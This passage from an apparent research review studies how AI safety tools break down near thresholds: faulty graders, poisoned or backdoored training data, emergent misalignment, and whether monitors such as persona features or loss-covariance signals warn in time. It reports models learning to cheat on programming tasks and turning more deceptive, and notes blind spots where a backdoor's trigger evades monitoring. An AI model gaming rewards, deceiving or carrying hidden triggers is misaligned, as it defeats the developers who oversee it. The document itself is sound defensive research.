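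| Repeated runs | Five per setting | Three per setting | Yes, for one model size |
| Sharper with scale | Predicted for longer training, untested | Untested | Unclear |

The biographies come closest to passing all four, but they are not a safety tool. Gu and colleagues found similar transitions in models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and on a task of calculating the slope of a line. Recall rose more steeply in the 410-million-parameter model than in the 70-million-parameter one, but the larger model also had four times as many biographies to learn, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

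Steering has passed two of the tests, and the results support a gradual decline. Anderson and colleagues used a continuous score and three runs per setting, and other measures, including a language model judge, mostly agreed. The researchers swapped at most 40% of the answers, below the 50% at which the vector should reverse.

The evidence for a real transition is weakest for emergent misalignment, because its usual score depends on a cut-off and Rao and colleagues could not reliably reproduce the sharp internal change that an earlier study reported.

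The grader is the best candidate for a decisive experiment, because the theory predicts both where the transition lies and how it should sharpen as training continues. Researchers could vary J from −0.2 to 0.2 in steps of 0.02, with ten runs at each of the 21 values and no penalty for moving away from the starting model. These 210 runs would be enough, because testing each one at several points during training would show whether the transition narrows in proportion to 1/t, where t is training time.

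## Whether monitoring can detect the approach to breakdown

A developer who knew that a safety tool was close to a threshold could clean the data or stop training before the tool failed. In some natural systems, scientists look for this kind of warning by measuring how quickly the system recovers from small disturbances, because recovery slows as the system nears a tipping point. *Early warning signals for synchronization transitions from partial observations* (Kato and Masuda, 2026) describes this effect, called critical slowing down, as a widely studied basis for early warnings of abrupt change, for example in ecosystems and the climate.

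### Slower recovery near a tipping point

Random events push a fish population above or below its usual size every year. If a fraction φ of each deviation remains a year later, a deviation takes ln 2/ln(1/φ) years to halve. φ is also the correlation between one year's size and the next, called the autocorrelation. The variance of the population's size is s²/(1 − φ²), where s² is the variance of the yearly disturbances.

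| Deviation left after a year (φ) | Years to halve a deviation | Variance, relative to the disturbances |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 50 |

At φ = 1 the population no longer recovers. Observers can therefore watch for rising variance and autocorrelation without having to disturb the system. *Neural models for prediction of spatially patterned phase transitions* (2025) cites two papers on this approach. Held and Kleinen applied a method of this kind to the climate in 2004, and Carpenter and Brock proposed rising variance as an indicator for ecosystems in 2006.

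Relying on variance alone can cause false alarms. If the weather becomes twice as erratic, s doubles and the variance quadruples, even though the population recovers as fast as before. The autocorrelation stays the same in that case, so a rise in both is better evidence that recovery is slowing.

Evidence from other sciences is mixed. *Echoes Before Collapse* (2025) cites two papers from 2010. In one, Drake and Griffen reported early warning signals of extinction in deteriorating environments. In the other, *Tipping points: early warning and wishful thinking*, Ditlevsen and Johnsen concluded that random fluctuations probably caused the abrupt climate shifts of the last ice age, which would make those shifts almost unpredictable. On epilepsy, *Critical Slowing Down in a Real Physical System* (2024) cites a 2019 paper that found no slowing before human seizures and a 2020 paper that proposed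 slowing as a marker of susceptibility to them. Both could be right, because a marker can show that seizures have become more likely without showing when the next one will start.

Collapse can also come without warning, according to the title of an ecological modelling paper cited in *Using covariance of node states to design early warning signals* (2025). *early warning signals for capabilities during training*, a LessWrong post, explains why the type of transition matters. If the system is like a ball in a valley, a second-order transition gradually flattens the valley until nothing holds the ball in place, so the ball rolls back more and more slowly after a push. In a first-order transition, a second valley becomes deeper than the first and the ball jumps across. The first valley can keep its shape throughout, in which case recovery never slows.

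Detection also depends on the choice of measurement. Kato and Masuda simulated networks of oscillators that suddenly synchronize. When they observed only a few oscillators, the variance of the group's synchrony gave a much weaker warning than two other statistics. Observing four well-chosen oscillators out of 100 worked nearly as well as observing all of them on two measures of success, but choosing the four required observing the whole network first.

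### Slow learning with a faulty grader

The law of motion that Rad and colleagues derived for reinforcement learning contains a similar slowdown. Suppose a model gives a bad answer with a small probability p, and the grader rejects a share f of correct answers. If f is above zero, the law reduces to

dp/dt = −(ηJ/σ₀)p², with σ₀ = √(f(1 − f)),

where η is the learning rate. It follows that 1/p grows at the constant rate ηJ/σ₀. Halving the error from p₀ means raising 1/p by 1/p₀, which takes a time of

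σ₀/(ηJp₀).

This halving time grows without limit as J approaches 0. If a grader passes 80% of correct answers and the share of wrong answers it passes rises from 30% to 70%, J falls from 0.5 to 0.1 and the halving time becomes five times as long. If that share reaches 78%, J is 0.02 and the halving time is 25 times its original length. For a grader that never rejects a correct answer, the halving time is about 0.83/(η√(Jp₀)), so the same fall in J from 0.5 to 0.02 makes it only five times as long.

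Learning also slows for other reasons. Since p₀ is in the denominator, a model that has cut its error from 10% to 1% needs ten times as long to halve it again, even if J has not changed. Learning is also slow when the questions are far too hard. With a perfect grader, the law implies that a model that is wrong 99% of the time improves at less than a hundredth of the speed of one that is wrong half the time.

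The reward curve that developers normally watch is even less informative. The share of answers that pass equals the pass rate of correct answers minus J × p. If the grader's error rates stay fixed, this share changes at a rate proportional to J², so it rises whether J is positive or negative. At J = −0.1, for example, the reward rises while the model gets worse. A developer could detect this by tracking the true error rate, but that requires knowing which answers are correct, and a developer who knew that could calculate J directly.

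Rising variance is not a dependable sign here either. p fluctuates at random because each update uses a limited number of answers. Rad and colleagues show that these fluctuations shrink as p approaches 0 or 1, so the variance depends on how good the model is as well as on J. A penalty for moving away from the starting model should also limit the slowdown, because it keeps pulling the model back even when J is 0. In their coding experiments, Rad and colleagues chose J in advance for each run instead of letting it drift towards zero, so the experiments do not test the slowdown as a warning.

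### Warning signs during training

Researchers have looked for more general signs that a model is about to change. A common test case is grokking, in which a model memorises its training examples and only much later, often suddenly, learns to solve new ones. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) compares six runs that grokked with six that did not. On one task, the runs that grokked showed a fall in a geometric measure of the model's attention heads, the parts that relate tokens to each other. The measure had dropped from about 1.0 to about a third by step 600, but stayed above 0.94 in the runs that did not grok. Grokking occurred between steps 600 and 1,400, so any warning came at most about 800 steps ahead.

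Such indicators can also give false alarms. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) identified runs in a standard grokking set-up that never grok, and used them to show that several common indicators are not enough on their own to predict grokking.

*From Density Matrices to Phase Transitions in Deep Learning* (Hennick and Corlouer, 2026) proposes a warning signal based on critical slowing down. The developer picks a fixed set of test examples and regularly records the model's loss on each one. A covariance matrix then describes which losses have recently risen and fallen together, and the signal is the variance of its eigenvalues. Suppose the losses on four examples each have a variance of 1. If they fluctuate independently, all four eigenvalues are 1 and the signal is 0. If they rise and fall identically, the eigenvalues are 4, 0, 0 and 0, and the signal is 3.

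The idea is that a new ability affects many examples at once, so their losses should start to move together before the ability works. Hennick and Corlouer proved that this signal gives early warning of second-order transitions. They tested it in four settings, including grokking and emergent misalignment. According to the LessWrong post, nearly all the tests used known transitions, so they could check when the signal rose relative to the transition. Emergent misalignment is the hardest of these cases to interpret because Rao and colleagues have doubts about its internal transition.

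A reader of the post objected that losses might also move together when a model learns a skill gradually. If so, the signal would not show that an abrupt change was coming. The post stresses that the result depends on which examples are chosen. This is a serious limitation for contaminated data, because if none of the examples contains an attacker's trigger, their losses may not change at all while the model learns the backdoor.

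An internal signal may also show a change without showing whether it is bad. In *Feature Lottery?* (2026), researchers disturbed the training of an image model by making its batches very small. After 25 batches, an internal measure separated this run from a normal one, while the difference in loss was still within the noise. But the early separation predicted an improvement in accuracy.

The clearest advance warnings concern numerical failures. In *Spectral Alignment as Predictor of Loss Explosion in Neural Network Training*, Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model in low precision until its loss exploded at around step 11,000. They compared a layer's inputs with the direction that the layer amplifies most. In a healthy layer, some inputs point along this direction and others against it. In the failing run, almost all inputs pointed the same way by about step 6,600, while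 the size of the weights did not look abnormal until around step 8,000. Bad data played no part in this failure, and a model can learn a planted behaviour without any numerical instability.

Predictions from ordinary training records may also miss the damage contamination does. Naik, Nguyen and Singh (2026), in *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry*, trained 23,788 small image classifiers for up to 15 epochs (passes through the data). Using the first five epochs and the training settings, they predicted, with an AUROC of at least 0.983, which runs would finish in the more accurate half. Their method needed thousands of finished runs for each combination of model and dataset, and it predicts accuracy on ordinary data, which contamination may not affect. In Pallakonda and colleagues' experiments, even the final loss hardly differed between strong and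 weak backdoors.

### The persona feature at 5% bad data

The best evidence that contamination can leave an early sign comes from Wang and colleagues' experiments fine-tuning GPT-4o on mixtures of data. They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare the model's activations before and after fine-tuning. They named one feature the "toxic persona" because it responds most strongly to quotes from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this feature made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it suppressed such answers in misaligned models.

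This feature was already substantially more active when insecure code or bad health advice made up only 5% of the fine-tuning data, while measured misalignment was still 0%. Misalignment appeared at higher shares, so a developer who saw the feature's activity rise would have had a reason to check the data before adding more from the same source.

The feature may have risen first because it is a more sensitive measure. An activation can increase slightly, whereas the misalignment score counts only answers bad enough to pass a cut-off. If the test used about 1,000 answers, a score of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.3%. If sensitivity explains the earlier rise, the feature was detecting damage that had already begun rather than an approaching transition, though detecting that damage would still be useful. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on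 programming tasks. That model scored 0% on the main misalignment test but was more deceptive on other tests.

Wang and colleagues found the toxic persona feature by studying models that were already misaligned and easy to provoke into misbehaving, so they knew what to look for. When they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, this feature and three linked to sarcasm were still among the 100 that had increased most. A developer without their knowledge would have had to pick out those four from the 100 as important.

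It is difficult to know which features to monitor. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, and most of the 200 features with the largest increases had nothing to do with alignment. They selected about 30 plausible candidates per model by hand, but strengthening these caused misalignment in only 20% of cases. The size of a feature's increase did not predict whether strengthening it would cause misalignment. A monitor that responded to any large change would therefore often raise false alarms. The researchers compared fully harmful datasets with harmless ones, so their results do not show whether the relevant features also rise in these models when only a small share of the data is harmful.

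### Detection and warning

A monitor can recognise failures accurately without giving any warning before they happen. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) studied repetition loops, in which a language model repeats itself until it reaches its length limit, in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*. They used three open models, sampled ten answers to each of 3,630 prompts, and marked the token at which each loop began. They then trained probes to raise an alarm before that point, setting the threshold so that at most 5% of healthy answers in a separate set triggered it.

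The probes' first alarms usually came before the loop began on two models, Apertus and Llama, with a median lead of 137 to 232 tokens. On the third, Mistral, most came after it began. Six simpler monitors that used only the text or the model's confidence gave early warnings hardly more often than random alarms did.

AUROC, the usual measure, did not show these differences. On Apertus, probes at every layer had an AUROC above 0.96, but the probe at the best layer flagged seven times as many of the 256 tokens before a loop as the probe at the worst layer. A rule that only checked whether an answer had reached the length limit also had an almost perfect AUROC, although it could not flag an answer until the damage was complete.

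The same method would work for contamination, even though these alarms concern a failure within one answer and contamination builds up across a dataset. To test the persona feature as a warning, researchers could fine-tune many models on harmless data and set the alarm level so that only 5% of them trigger it. They could then raise the share of bad data in small steps and record whether the alarm or the misalignment came first. Wang and colleagues' result at 5% bad data is promising, but without such a test nobody knows how often the feature would also rise after harmless fine-tuning.

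### What a developer can measure

For most tools, a developer can learn more by measuring the quantity that controls the threshold than by waiting for a general sign of instability. Which method to use depends on what causes the threshold:

| Method | Cause of a threshold it could reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Audit the grader | A training signal close to changing sign | Mistakes the model has not yet learned to exploit |
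| Relabel random examples | Preference labels close to 50% wrong | Rare planted examples |
| Track scores and probabilities | A rank, cut-off or all-or-nothing metric; a late response to a biased reward model | Behaviour that needs an unknown trigger |
| Monitor internal features | A malicious character replacing a helpful one | Features that nobody has linked to harm |
| Add known bad data in test runs | Any cause that the added data reproduces, including a minimum number of examples | Other kinds of bad data |

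To audit a grader, people establish which of a sample of answers are correct, and the developer counts how many correct and wrong ones the grader passes. The difference between the two pass rates is an estimate of J, with a standard error of at most

√(0.25/n₊ + 0.25/n₋),

where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of correct and wrong answers. With 200 of each, this is 0.05, so a J of 0.1 is two standard errors from 0. An estimate would still fall short of that mark about half the time when the true J is 0.1. For a 95% chance of reaching it, the developer needs about 660 of each. Distinguishing a J of 0.02 from 0 at two standard errors takes 5,000 of each.

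An average J can hide tasks on which the grader is misleading. If J is 0.8 on 90% of tasks and −0.5 on the rest, the average is still 0.67. According to Zhang, an audit of two public sets of programming tasks found that 25–28.5% of the tasks it checked accepted at least one wrong solution. In a separate audit, Zhang took 16 solutions per task from the untrained model and looked for those that passed the original tests but failed a larger set. Each task's resulting score had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the reward such programs later received on that task. This second audit therefore showed in advance where the grader would reward suspect code, though not how much harm this would do.

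A developer should repeat the audit during training, using the current model's answers, because the grader's error rates can change as the model learns, as they did in Egashira and colleagues' experiments. If each audit uses 200 correct and 200 wrong answers, the difference in J between two audits has a standard error of up to 0.07. A fall in J from 0.5 to 0.3 would therefore be a clear warning, but a fall to 0.4 could be chance.

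Random checks of preference data work well for common errors. If 20% of labels are wrong, relabelling a random sample of 400 gives an estimate of the error rate with a standard error of two percentage points, as long as the new labels are reliable. That is accurate enough to show how far the dataset is from the steep part of the curve. Random checks are impractical for finding a few planted documents. If one document in a million is bad, a reviewer would have to check about three million to have a 95% chance of finding one, which would take 25,000 hours at 30 seconds each.

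Continuous measures can reveal a threshold that comes from a late stage of training. In Rando and Tramèr's experiment, the reward model's score gap in favour of harmful answers grew even at doses too low to change the final model. A developer could have used that gap in the odds formula to estimate how close the final model was to harmful behaviour, but would have needed the trigger to measure it.

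Adding known errors to the data measures the remaining margin more directly, and works even if the existing error rate is unknown. The developer trains several copies of a tool on the real data with, for example, an extra 0%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 25% of the labels flipped, and finds the point at which performance becomes unacceptable. Suppose earlier experiments showed that the tool fails when the remaining signal, 1 − 2ε, drops to 0.2, where ε is the fraction of labels that are wrong. If the test runs reach this point with 25% extra flips, which halve the signal, then the signal was 0.4 before, and about 30% of the labels were already wrong.

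Graders need a different version of this test. Reversing a randomly chosen fraction a of verdicts multiplies J by 1 − 2a, so a positive J becomes negative only if a exceeds 50%. To test what happens when J is negative, the developer has to add errors that favour wrong answers, for example by passing more of them. This is possible only on tasks where a trusted grader can identify the wrong answers.

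The test runs should resemble the real training as closely as the budget allows, with several runs at each level of contamination. A developer can plant a harmless hidden trigger and count how many examples the model needs to learn it. That count applies only to similar behaviours and does not show whether someone else has already planted a trigger in the data.
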